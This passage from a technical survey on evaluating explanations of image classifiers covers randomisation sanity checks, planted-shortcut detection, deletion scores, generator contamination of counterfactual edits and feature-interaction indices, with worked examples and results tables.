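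These results made many researchers wary of maps that merely look convincing, but later work found flaws in the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images of two objects, only one of which determined the label. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed on these tasks, so the original failure depended partly on the task.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raised a more basic objection, that the test rewards noise. One common measure of similarity between two maps $A$ and $B$, called SSIM, contains the factor

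$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the maps within a small patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. If both maps are random noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the similarity. A method that ignored the classifier and returned fresh noise every time would get an excellent score. Gradients of deep networks resemble noise, which may be part of the reason that they do well.

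Binder and colleagues also argue that a correct map should stay partly the same after the randomisation. If the early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, random weights in later layers can't make the output depend on it, so the lake should stay dark on the map. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers in a network with connections that skip over layers, its scores for the 1,000 classes remained correlated with the original ones. In their experiments, Guided Backpropagation did badly on the randomisation test but clearly beat the gradient and Integrated Gradients on a test that covers parts of the image.

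The verdict can also depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested maps that a network produces as part of its own calculation. After full randomisation, their cosine similarity to the originals was 0.963, which suggests failure, but the overlap between the top 10% of patches had fallen to 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps with only positive values. For example, two-patch maps with values (5, 4) and (4, 5) have a similarity of 0.98, although the order is reversed.

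Researchers still use the test in 2026, but more cautiously. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats the test as a complementary diagnostic. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* includes at least one randomisation check in its reporting checklist, and advises against basing strong claims about a model's reasoning on a method that is largely insensitive to the model's parameters. This seems the right use for the test, because a map that really ignores the weights can't explain the classifier, but a better score doesn't mean that one method is more faithful than another.

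### Whether maps reveal an unknown shortcut

A developer who inspects maps usually hopes to find a problem that nobody has thought of. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) deliberately built shortcuts into classifiers to test whether maps would reveal them. They used X-rays of hands (to estimate bone age), X-rays of knees, and photographs of dog breeds. In the training images of one class, they added a hospital tag, added stripes, or blurred the background.

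They then tested the shortcut by adding the artefact to images from other classes. A network counted as a shortcut network if this moved more than 85% of those images into the chosen class. For a normal network, the share had to be below 10%. The table gives results for the hospital tag on the hand X-rays, using SSIM to compare maps. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the image.

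| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network's map of a tagged image, against the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network's map of a tagged image, against the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut and normal networks' maps of the same untagged image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

When an image contains the tag and the network uses it, the maps highlight it (first row). But they also highlight the tag considerably when the network ignores it (second row), so a highlighted tag is weak evidence of a shortcut. On the dog photographs, the gradient maps of the normal network matched the tag slightly better than those of the shortcut network (0.76 against 0.71). For the blurred background, none of the methods reliably indicated the shortcut, even when the researchers knew what to look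 for.

The third row represents a developer who doesn't know about the tag and inspects images without one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not reveal the problem. The Guided Backpropagation results support this conclusion, since the two networks' maps look alike. For the other methods, a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 is weak by their own rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. But a developer usually has no normal network to compare with, and a map of an untagged image could not highlight a tag. In an accompanying user study, participants who hadn't been told about possible shortcuts did not reliably reject the faulty networks.

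*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replied that some explanations may be effective after all. It measures how well explanations distinguish networks that use a shortcut from normal ones, and finds that they often contain this information in a form people can't see. The two results are compatible, because a statistical comparison of many maps might expose a shortcut that a person looking at a few heatmaps would miss. Such a comparison requires examples of networks with and without the shortcut.

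### Deletion and insertion scores

Most papers that propose a new map support it with deletion and insertion scores, which test its predictions directly. The deletion score is the area under the curve of the classifier's confidence as patches are removed, starting with the highest-ranked. This is roughly the average confidence. Suppose an image has three patches and the confidence starts at 0.9. If it falls to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 under one ranking, the average of the four values is 0.375. If it falls to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1 under another, the average is 0.625. The first ranking is better because it puts the important patch first. For insertion, which restores the patches in the same order, a higher score is better.

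Confidence may fall because of whatever replaces the removed patches, as with the grey squares in occlusion. One earlier benchmark addressed this by also removing the pixels from the training images and retraining the classifier, and several methods then performed about as well as a random ranking. But the retrained network is a different classifier and may have learned to use whatever evidence was left.

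Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much the replacement matters. They used 116 test scans to test maps of a classifier that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. The classifier is a transformer, a network that processes an image as patches and combines them using attention weights, so the researchers could use attention masking as well as three replacement values. Attention masking makes the network skip a patch. The "black" and "white" values were more extreme than anything in the scans. The table gives deletion scores for a random ranking and three of the methods. Gradient Attention Rollout combines gradients with attention weights from every layer, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM.

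| Ranking | Black | White | Scan's darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, all the methods score about as well as a random ranking. All the scores are near one third, the average a three-class classifier would get if it gave every scan the same output. This is probably because a few black patches are enough to disrupt the classifier, so the order of removal hardly matters. With attention masking, the best methods do far better than random.

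The results of Poolpol and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement. The same two methods lead in every column, and the differences between them are well within the margin of error. Using the scan's own darkest value separates the methods almost as well as attention masking does, so the damage comes mainly from extreme values. The classifier was right on only 57% of the scans, and attention masking is not available for every kind of network.

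A perfect deletion score would show only that a map predicts the effect of replacing patches with grey, black or nothing. A user may instead want to know what happens if the hair gets darker, which the same map may predict wrongly. Kavak and Wachinger found that averaging over random baselines greatly improved deletion scores, so maps can get better at predicting the effect of removal. That result doesn't conflict with the impossibility theorem, which is about changes near the original image.

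### Asking the classifier directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know, making the relevant changes to the input, and running the classifier on the results. This takes very little computation for a single question. Testing whether a particular darkening of the hair lowers the score for "blond" takes two runs, one on the photograph and one on the darkened copy. Integrated Gradients takes far more computation and doesn't settle the question.

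Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that when features may act together, the number of classifier runs needed for a reliable answer grows exponentially with the number of features, and is about 20,000 for 10 pixels. With only two possible shades per pixel, 10 pixels have 1,024 combinations and 20 pixels have more than a million. The grey square in Agarwal and Nguyen's occlusion test covers 841 pixels, which have far too many combinations to test them all. Testing a few larger changes, such as a different hair colour or a missing tag, requires fewer runs, but any finite set of tests can miss a response that occurs only between the tested values.

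Someone also has to choose the changes. A developer who suspects the hospital tag can erase it from 100 X-rays and count how many predictions change, which is stronger evidence than 100 heatmaps, but nobody will run that test without first thinking of the tag. The edits must also look realistic, or the test has the same weakness as deletion scores. A generator can help with both problems by proposing realistic changes that nobody had listed. StylEx does this by searching through its style coordinates, but it can test only the changes its generator has learned to make.

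## Whether the edited image reflects the classifier or the generator

The classifier and the generator both affect what an edited image looks like. The classifier's scores guide the search for an edit, and the generator determines which images the search can produce. A viewer who compares the edited photograph with the original can't tell which network a given change came from.

### Additions, omissions and repairs

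A generator may change features that the classifier ignores. Suppose a classifier's score for "blond" is $2h - 1$, where $h$ is the lightness of the hair. The score does not depend on the amount of makeup, $m$. A photograph with $h = 1$ and $m = 1$ scores 1, so the classifier labels it blond. A counterfactual method lowers $h$ by 1 and $m$ by 0.8. The hair contributes $2 \times (-1) = -2$ to the change in score and the makeup contributes $0 \times (-0.8) = 0$, so the score falls to −1 and the label changes. A viewer sees darker hair and much less makeup, and may well conclude that the classifier uses both.

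A flawless generator would make the same edit. Suppose that in its training photographs hair lightness and makeup each have a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.8. Let $w = (2, 0)$ be the classifier's weights and $\Sigma$ the table of variances and correlations. Among all edits that lower the score by 2, the one that departs least from the usual pattern of variation is

$$\Delta = -2\,\frac{\Sigma w}{w^{\top} \Sigma w} = -\tfrac{2}{4}\,(2,\ 1.6) = (-1,\ -0.8), \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

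The shortest move through the latent space of a simple linear generator gives the same result. Dark-haired people in these photographs usually wear less makeup, so removing some makeup makes the edited face more typical. This extra change occurs because the edited image has to be plausible, and a better generator would still make it.

A generator can also leave out a feature that the classifier does use. Suppose a horse classifier's score is $3t + b - 3.5$, where $t$ is 1 if the photograph has a copyright tag and $b$ is 1 if the animal has a horse's body. A tagged photograph of a horse scores 0.5. Erasing the tag would lower the score to −2.5, but a generator that can't draw or erase small lettering can't make that edit. Changing the body lowers the score to −0.5, which flips the decision. This edit is valid and realistic, but it makes the classifier look as if it recognises horses by their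 shape. If the classifier used only the tag, the search would fail, and the failure would warn the user. The ordinary StyleGAN2 gave such a warning when it flipped no decisions about retinas.

In the third form of contamination, the generator makes a poor classifier look sensible. A digit classifier might label all sorts of scrawls as sevens. If the generator can draw only well-formed sevens, every counterfactual seven will be well formed, and the viewer will conclude that the classifier has learned what a seven looks like. This is the main concern of Altmeyer and colleagues, who argue that using a generator shifts the task of learning what realistic data look like from the classifier to the generator.

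### Sampling from the classifier itself

The paper's example uses three methods to turn an image of a nine into a seven, for a simple network that classified more than 90% of test digits correctly. The first method only tries to stay close to the original image. The second lowers the classifier's uncertainty, and the third, REVISE, searches the latent codes of a VAE. All three edits were valid, meaning the network classified them as sevens, so we can't use validity to decide which is the best explanation.

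Altmeyer and colleagues therefore define faithfulness separately from plausibility. A counterfactual $x'$ is plausible if it could be a sample from $p(x \mid y^+)$, the real distribution of images in the target class $y^+$. It is faithful if it could be a sample from $p_\theta(x \mid y^+)$, the distribution implied by the classifier, whose parameters are $\theta$. If the classifier has learned the target class poorly, a faithful counterfactual should look unrealistic.

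To draw samples from an ordinary classifier, they treat the negative of the target class's logit as an energy $E_\theta$, so that images with a high logit have low energy and count as probable. The program starts from a random image and repeats the step

$$x_{j+1} = x_j - \frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\, \nabla_x E_\theta(x_j \mid y^+) + \epsilon\, r_j$$

500 times, where $\epsilon$ sets the step size and $r_j$ is fresh random noise. Each step raises the logit a little and shakes the image a little. Unfaithfulness is then the average distance between the counterfactual and $n$ such samples $\hat{x}_i$:

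$$\text{unfaith}(x') = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{dist}(x', \hat{x}_i).$$

Implausibility is the same average with real training examples in place of the samples.

The ECCCo method uses no generator. It searches for an input that minimises the sum of four terms: the classification error for the target class, the distance from the original, the energy, and a penalty for uncertainty. The penalty relies on conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to work out which labels are credible for each input, and it grows when several labels remain credible.

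The table compares ECCCo with REVISE and with the plain search that only stays close to the original. It covers handwritten digits and tabular data on Californian housing. The "joint" classifiers were trained to generate examples as well as classify them. Lower is better in both columns, but the housing and digit rows use different distance measures.

| Data and classifier | Method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
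|---|---|---|---|
| Housing, ordinary ensemble | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| | Plain search | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| Housing, joint ensemble | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| | Plain search | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| Digits, simple network | ECCCo | 0.243 | 0.420 |
| | REVISE | 0.248 | 0.301 |
| | Plain search | 0.247 | 0.344 |
| Digits, convolutional network | ECCCo | 0.248 | 0.387 |
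| | REVISE | 0.248 | 0.301 |
| | Plain search | 0.249 | 0.335 |

The first block shows the pattern that Altmeyer and colleagues warn about. REVISE's edits resemble real data far more than the other methods' edits do, but they are nearly as far from the ordinary ensemble's own samples as the plain search's edits are. With the joint ensemble, REVISE is as faithful as ECCCo. So a generator seems to reduce faithfulness most when the classifier hasn't learned what the data look like, and only a little when it has.

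The evidence from images is much weaker. ECCCo's lead on the simple network is 0.005, or about 2%, and on the convolutional network it ties with REVISE. The comparison also favours ECCCo, because ECCCo minimises the same energy that is used to generate the samples in the test.

### Whether an ordinary classifier implies any images at all

A more basic problem with applying this definition to ordinary classifiers is that two classifiers can make the same predictions on every image, yet sampling from them can produce completely different images. A classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between its logits, so logits of 3 for "seven" and 1 for "nine" give the same probabilities as logits of 103 and 101. Adding 100 to every logit whenever the input is grey static would therefore leave all the classifier's predictions unchanged. But the sampling procedure favours images with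 high logits, so it would now produce grey static for "seven".

Joint training removes most of this freedom because it also teaches the network which images should have high logits overall. The sampled digits that Altmeyer and colleagues display come from a jointly trained ensemble, and many are legible. Samples from an ordinary network may be illegible. If they look like static, every readable digit would be about equally far from them, which could explain why all the unfaithfulness values for digits lie between 0.243 and 0.250.

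Averaging distances can also make a blurry blend count as more faithful than a perfect sample. Suppose a classifier implies three images, each a distance of 1 from the other two. A counterfactual identical to one of them has an average distance of $(0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.67$, while a blend of all three, at the centre of the triangle they form, has a lower average of 0.58. For images, Altmeyer and colleagues replaced straight-line distance with a measure of structural dissimilarity, which is closer to human judgement. They acknowledge that the distance has to suit each kind of data and that the field would benefit from a universal measure.

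Their definition explains well why a good-looking counterfactual image can be suspect, but so far little evidence supports using it to rank explanation methods for ordinary image classifiers.

### Realistic edits that exploit a quirk

In the opposite failure, the edit looks realistic but changes the decision only because of a local quirk of the classifier, such as a small dip in its score of the kind the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer is meant to smooth out.

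In 2025 Bender and colleagues measured how common such edits are by counting how many flipped decisions carried over to a fresh imitation of the classifier. The results were worst on CelebA faces to which they had added a copyright tag that correlated with smiling. DiME flipped 88.5% of the classifier's decisions, but only 12.4% of those flips carried over. The figure was 14.8% for FastDiME and 55.9% for ACE, though ACE flipped only 34% of decisions. All of the flips by the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer, which itself searches with an imitation, carried over. On a vision transformer, its figure dropped to 63.9%.

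Zaher and colleagues found a similar gap with photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals. They report two versions of FID, one computed with an ordinary network and one with an adversarially robust network. The semantic margin is positive when robust features place an edited image among real images of the target class. The two Riemannian searches correct for how the generator stretches its latent space, one using pixel distances and the other using the classifier's own features.

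| Method | Decisions flipped | Ordinary FID | Robust FID | Semantic margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 98% | 18.5 | 50.1 | −0.48 |
| Plain latent search | 92% | 23.5 | 46.7 | −0.14 |
| Riemannian, pixel distance | 96% | 12.9 | 37.8 | 0.03 |
| Riemannian, classifier features | 94% | 12.7 | 28.3 | 0.05 |
| Their method | 95% | 8.3 | 9.1 | 0.74 |

All five methods flip nearly every decision. The two Riemannian searches also produce fairly realistic images as measured by ordinary FID, but their margins are close to zero, so many of their "dog" images are not close to images of real dogs.

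Like an adversarial example made of noise, such an edit is useful to a developer looking for weaknesses, but it would mislead someone who wants to know how the classifier usually tells cats from dogs.

The remedy can also make the edited image reflect a network other than the classifier. Zaher and colleagues use a robust network to help choose the edit, and the semantic margin also relies on robust features. Suppose the classifier depends on fine fur texture that the robust network barely responds to. Their method would tend to change the animal's shape instead, so the classifier would appear to rely on more sensible features than it does. Tightening the constraints leaves the search less room to exploit quirks but gives other networks more influence over the image.

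### Edits made without the classifier

*Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) doesn't use a classifier. It starts with two sets of images, such as healthy brain scans and scans with tumours. An encoder turns each scan into a StyleGAN2 code, and a second network splits the code into a common part $c$, for anatomy that both sets share, and a salient part $s$, for whatever is specific to one set. The two parts must add up to the original code.

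To keep $c$ and $s$ separate, He and Gori train two adversarial models. One predicts from $c$ alone which set a scan came from, and the other predicts $s$ from $c$. They train the splitting network to make both predictions fail. To add a tumour to a healthy scan $x$, the program takes the salient part $s_y$ from a tumour scan $y$ and decodes $c_x + s_y$. A final step restores fine detail.

The method uses a tumour classifier only at the end, to score the results. The classifier's decision changed on 95.3% of scans when the method added a tumour and on 91.4% when it removed one. The corresponding rates for ACE, which follows the classifier's gradient, were 97.7% and 89.5%. Edits made without the classifier therefore flipped its decisions about as often as edits made using it, so a high flip rate is very weak evidence that the edits reflect the classifier.

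He and Gori regard independence from the classifier as an advantage, since guidance from a classifier can introduce the classifier's shortcuts into the image. It is an advantage for someone studying how the two sets of scans differ, but someone checking a classifier wants to see its shortcuts. If every tumour scan came from a machine that leaves a mark in the corner, the salient part would probably include the mark whether or not the classifier used it.

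They also concede that, without strong assumptions, data of this kind can't determine a unique correct split between common and salient parts. In their brain scans, a simple classifier using the common part could still guess correctly 58% of the time which set a scan came from, compared with 50% for a perfect split. Edits like these could still be a useful baseline, because if a classifier-guided edit looks the same as one made without the classifier, the guidance has added little.

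### Testing the finished image

The easiest control is to run the real classifier on the finished image. This matters most for methods that search with an approximation of the classifier, because an edit that changes the approximation's prediction may not change the real classifier's prediction once the image is generated. It also helps to run the classifier on an unedited copy that has passed through the generator. If the copy's score differs from the original's, copying errors account for part of the effect.

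The imitation network from the 2025 experiments rules out flips that depend on one particular set of weights. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* that it doesn't rule out a pattern that fools every classifier trained on the same data. Neither test detects an addition. In the makeup example, the real classifier and a good imitation would both flip, because both respond to the hair.

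Another check is whether the edit changed the intended feature. The DiDAE method edits an image by changing one feature at a time in a large pretrained network's encoding of it. It then encodes the finished image again to see whether that feature changed in the requested direction. Of 309 edits along one direction that flipped an approximation of the classifier, only 4 flipped the real classifier and changed the intended feature.

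An edit that passes the check contains the requested change, but it may contain others too. When the requested feature was railway tracks, the generator often recomposed the whole scene instead of adding rails. Bender and colleagues applied a stricter test to synthetic images that each contained several three-digit numbers. They switched off the feature for one number and kept the edit only if that was the only feature off when they encoded the result. For photographs, such a test can miss changes to features it does not measure.

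### Changing one feature at a time

The easiest way to find changes that the generator added is to apply each change separately, as StylEx does with its style coordinates. In the makeup example, removing only the makeup leaves the classifier's score at 1, while darkening only the hair lowers it to −1.

Recording the change in score is better than checking only whether the decision flips, because a feature can matter a great deal without flipping the decision by itself. Bender and colleagues trained a CelebA classifier that relied on both hair colour and sex. When DiDAE changed one of these, the other still counted towards the original class, and whether the decision flipped was "close to a coin toss".

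This control needs a generator that can change features separately, which many methods lack. The diffusion autoencoder, for example, crosses a linear classifier's boundary in a single direction, which on CelebA changed hair colour, sex and makeup together. DiDAE gets its directions from human labels or from patterns in the data, but those from patterns may not match anything a person would recognise. On simple images of squares, the directions for position were rotated, so each mixed horizontal and vertical movement. Restricting the edit to one region achieves a similar separation for features in different parts of the image.

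Changing features separately also makes the edited images less plausible. A dark-haired woman with very heavy makeup may be rare in CelebA, and the classifier may respond unusually to such an image. The control stops the generator from changing features together, but it does so by requiring images that the generator would not normally produce.

### Replacing the generator or randomising the classifier

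If an extra change comes from the generator's training data, a generator trained on different data should not make it. In the earlier formula, setting the correlation between hair and makeup to zero changes the edit from $(-1, -0.8)$ to $(-1, 0)$. If the classifier instead uses makeup slightly, with weights $(2, 0.5)$, the edit with uncorrelated data is about $(-0.94, -0.24)$, so the makeup still changes. The classifier probably uses any feature that still changes after such a swap of generators.

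Replacing the generator with another one trained on the same photographs is a much weaker test of additions, because both will have learned the same correlation. It can still reveal omissions, as the comparison between StylEx and an ordinary StyleGAN2 did.

The reverse experiment keeps the generator and replaces the classifier with an untrained one. Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023) did this in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*. They used a diffusion model to edit 300 ImageNet photographs from six classes, each towards a similar class, for example from cheetah to leopard. As in DVCE, the classifier under study and an adversarially robust network both guided the edit. The study tested six trained classifiers and one with random weights, then used the other trained classifiers to label each one's edited images.

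The table gives results for the random network and for ConvNeXt, an accurate modern classifier. The third column gives the range across the other trained classifiers. Perceptual distance measures how much the edited image differs from the original, using the features of a trained network.

| Network under study | Helper | Edits it put in the target class | Edits others put in the target class | Perceptual distance |
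|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | Yes | 95% | 28–54% | 0.29 |
| ConvNeXt | No | 83% | 1–20% | 0.25 |
| Random weights | Yes | 0% | 14–23% | 0.26 |
| Random weights | No | 0% | 0–4% | 0.22 |

With the helper switched on, the method converted up to 23% of the photographs into convincing examples of the target class, even though the network being explained had learned nothing about the classes. The effect nearly vanished when Väth and colleagues switched the helper off, so the contamination came from the helper and not the diffusion model.

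The ConvNeXt rows suggest that the helper also makes trained classifiers look better than they are. Without it, the method flipped 83% of ConvNeXt's decisions, but other classifiers assigned few of the edited images to the target class. Much of the recognisable content in the ordinary edits therefore seems to come from the helper.

The last column also raises a concern about the diffusion model. Even without the helper, the images edited for the random network differed from their originals by 0.22, compared with 0.25 for ConvNeXt. Random gradients may have caused some of this, and perceptual distances don't simply add up. Still, the classifier probably had no part in many of the differences a viewer sees between an edited photograph and its original.

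Väth and colleagues recommend discarding any edited image that the classifier under study does not assign to the target class. This would remove all of the random network's images but would not reveal the helper's influence on ConvNeXt, whose edits mostly flip the decision.

### Planted shortcuts and the unbiasedness score

Researchers can plant a known shortcut to test whether a method misses features that the classifier uses. The copyright tag on the CelebA faces is an example, since the researchers knew exactly where it was. In 2026, Bender and colleagues planted a more natural shortcut by filtering a classifier's training data to keep only fireboats with a visible water jet and lifeboats without one. If a method's edits never show the planted feature, the method has missed something that the classifier uses. If they do show it, the generator can draw that feature, which is only weak evidence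 that it can draw others.

The experiment also needs a comparison classifier that ignores the shortcut. If the edits add or remove the tag for both classifiers, the change comes from the generator.

When two features compete, Bender and colleagues measure whether the edits favour the right one with a score they call unbiasedness. They first look at images where the two features point to different labels, such as blond men in a dataset where most blond people are women. The dominant feature is the one that the classifier's prediction follows more often, and $\nu$ is the share of these images on which it does so. A separate network, the oracle, then measures how much each feature changed in every edit. If $p$ is the share of edits in which the dominant feature changed at least as much as the other, the score is

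$$r = \frac{p}{\nu}, \qquad \text{unbiasedness} = e^{-|\ln r|},$$

which equals $r$ or $1/r$, whichever is smaller. Suppose the classifier follows sex on 80% of the conflicting images. If sex is the larger change in 60% of the edits, the score is $0.6/0.8 = 0.75$. At 80% the score is 1, and at 100% it falls back to 0.8, because the edits now overstate the dominant feature. A forerunner from 2025, the dominant rate, had no such correction, and the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer scored 103.9% on it.

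On the CelebA classifier for blond hair, unbiasedness was 77.9% for the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer, 72.3% for DiDAE, 48.6% for DiME, 33.5% for FastDiME and 24.0% for the diffusion autoencoder. FastDiME's result varied widely between runs. The oracle was trained on the same human labels that define DiDAE's directions on this dataset, which Bender and colleagues note gives DiDAE an advantage.

The score compares frequencies across a dataset, so it can be perfect even when individual explanations are wrong. In the example above, a method that picked the dominant feature at random 80% of the time would score 1, even if it picked the wrong feature for many of the photographs. The score also ignores the size of the other change, as long as the dominant one is at least as large. In the makeup example, the classifier always relies on the hair, so $\nu = 1$. If the two changes are measured on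 the same scale, every edit changes the hair by 1 and the makeup by 0.8, so $p = 1$ as well, and the contaminated edits get a perfect score. Detecting them would require weighting each change by its separate effect on the classifier's output, and measuring those effects requires changing one feature at a time.

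## Features spread over the whole image that act in combination

A warm colour cast covers every pixel of a photograph, so an attribution map can't mark it in any particular place. If the cast matters only when the photograph also has a fine texture, the map can't show that either, because one score per pixel can't represent an effect that depends on two features together. Counterfactual images are mostly better at showing features without a location, as their advocates say. They say the same of combinations of features, but a single edited image does little better than a map at showing these.

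### Features without a location

Suppose a classifier's score is simply the average brightness of the image,

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i,$$

where each pixel value $x_i$ runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. Against a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives pixel $i$ an attribution of $x_i / n$. The attributions add up to the score, as they should, but the map is a dimmed copy of the photograph. In a picture of a bride, the white dress would be the brightest part of the map, and a viewer might well conclude that the classifier recognises dresses. Darkening the whole picture evenly would show the real rule at a glance.

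Texture causes a different problem. A classifier might measure it by the contrast between neighbouring pixels, for example $f(x) = (x_1 - x_2)^2$. For brightnesses of 0.5 and 0.6, the score is 0.01. Integrated Gradients assigns the pixels $0.5 \times (0.5 - 0.6) = -0.05$ and $0.6 \times (0.6 - 0.5) = 0.06$. These values also add up to the score, but they have opposite signs and each is several times the score in magnitude. Over a finely textured surface, the map becomes a speckle of positive and negative values that looks like noise.

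Real classifiers show similar effects. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) reports a negative result for attribution maps of networks that detect AI-generated images, where the evidence is "a distributed texture statistic rather than a compact object". Its test replaces a region with the matching pixels of a paired source image instead of a grey square, so the failure can't be an artifact of grey squares. The paper limits its conclusion to this task.

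*AgroVisNet* (2026) tested attribution maps on 200 images from a classifier of leaf diseases. Removing the highest-ranked pixels lowered the classifier's confidence more slowly than removing pixels at random. The deletion scores, where lower is better, were 0.356 and 0.340 for the maps and 0.225 for the random control. The paper attributes this to the leaf filling most of the frame with evidence spread across it, so much of the evidence remains after one region is removed. Random removal may also do more damage because it disturbs the texture of the whole leaf. The maps beat the control on insertion, so they carried some information about which parts of the leaf were enough for a diagnosis.

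Attribution methods can also score named properties instead of pixels. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* uses a dataset of image descriptors to score each described property of a counterfactual edit. A property such as "warm colour" could then be scored without being assigned a location. However, these scores measure how much each property changed between the original image and the counterfactual, and a property can change a great deal without affecting the classifier's output.

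Another reply is to choose a better baseline, such as the same photograph without the colour cast. Completeness then guarantees that the attributions add up to the cast's total effect on the score. But anyone who has both photographs can get that number by running the classifier on each and subtracting one score from the other.

### Three rules with the same attribution scores

Suppose an ideal attribution method could score the colour cast and the texture directly, so that location no longer mattered. Let $a$ be 1 if the photograph has a warm colour cast and $b$ be 1 if it has a fine texture. The photograph has both features and the baseline has neither. Three classifiers combine them in different ways:

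- "Both" has the score $ab$.
- "Either" has the score $a + b - ab$.
- "Average" has the score $(a + b)/2$.

On the straight line from the baseline to the photograph, $a$ and $b$ both equal $\alpha$. The gradients with respect to $a$ are $b$, $1 - b$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}$, so the colour cast's attributions are

$$\int_0^1 \alpha \, d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \int_0^1 (1 - \alpha) \, d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \int_0^1 \tfrac{1}{2} \, d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

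The texture gets the same score under each rule, because swapping $a$ and $b$ leaves the rule unchanged. Any method that satisfies completeness and gives interchangeable features equal scores, such as SHAP, must produce these scores.

Now suppose each classifier outputs "yes" when its score is above 0.4. The table gives the scores for the photograph and three edited versions.

| Version of the photograph | Both | Either | Average |
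|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and textured (original) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Warm only | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Textured only | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under "both", removing one feature flips the decision. Under "either" and "average", the decision flips only when both features are gone.

A single counterfactual therefore doesn't identify the rule. If it removes only the colour cast, it excludes "either" and "average", but it fits a classifier that ignores texture just as well as it fits "both". If it removes both features, "either" and "average" remain possible, and so does "both" unless the search is known to make the smallest possible change. If the threshold were 0.6 instead of 0.4, removing one feature would also flip "average", making it look like "both".

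Running the classifier on all four versions settles the question, provided that one records the scores. (With the threshold at 0.4, "either" and "average" give the same decision on every version.) A simple sum then measures the interaction:

$$f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0).$$

The interaction between two features equals 1 for "both", where neither feature has an effect without the other; −1 for "either", where each can stand in for the other; and 0 for "average", where their effects add up. Ten features have 1,024 combinations, but checking every pair against the original photograph takes only 56 images: the original, ten with one feature removed and 45 with two removed.

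### Interaction indices

Attribution methods can also score pairs of features. The Shapley interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens proposed in 1999, averages the four-term sum over all possible settings of the other features. If $v(S)$ is the output when the features in the set $S$ have their values from the photograph and the others have reference values, the index for features $i$ and $j$ among $n$ is

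$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 2)!}{(n-1)!} \big[ v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S) \big].$$

With only two features, it reduces to the sum above and gives 1, −1 and 0 for the three rules.

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, proposed a version based on gradients, called Integrated Hessians. The attribution that Integrated Gradients gives to feature $i$ is itself a function of the input, so they apply Integrated Gradients a second time and ask how much of that attribution is due to feature $j$. For two different features the result is

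$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j) \int_0^1 \!\! \int_0^1 \alpha \beta \, \frac{\partial^2 f\big(x' + \alpha\beta(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i \, \partial x_j} \, d\alpha \, d\beta.$$

The second derivative measures how much the effect of one feature changes as the other changes. In the example, it is 1 for "both", −1 for "either" and 0 for "average". The integral of $\alpha\beta$ is $\tfrac{1}{4}$. The rest of a feature's attribution, after subtracting its interactions, counts as its own effect.

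| Rule | Ordinary attribution of each feature | Own effect of each feature | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Either | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The interaction counts twice, once as the colour's effect on the texture's credit and once as the texture's effect on the colour's credit, so each row's own effects and interactions add up to 1. The scores now distinguish the three rules, but they can still be misread. Under the "both" rule, the colour cast has an own effect of 1/4, although a photograph with only the colour cast scores 0.

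Janizek and colleagues give the example of a network whose output is high when exactly one of two features is on and low otherwise. Integrated Gradients assigns zero credit to each feature when both are off or both are on. When both are on, Integrated Hessians finds a negative interaction, which shows that the features cancel each other out.

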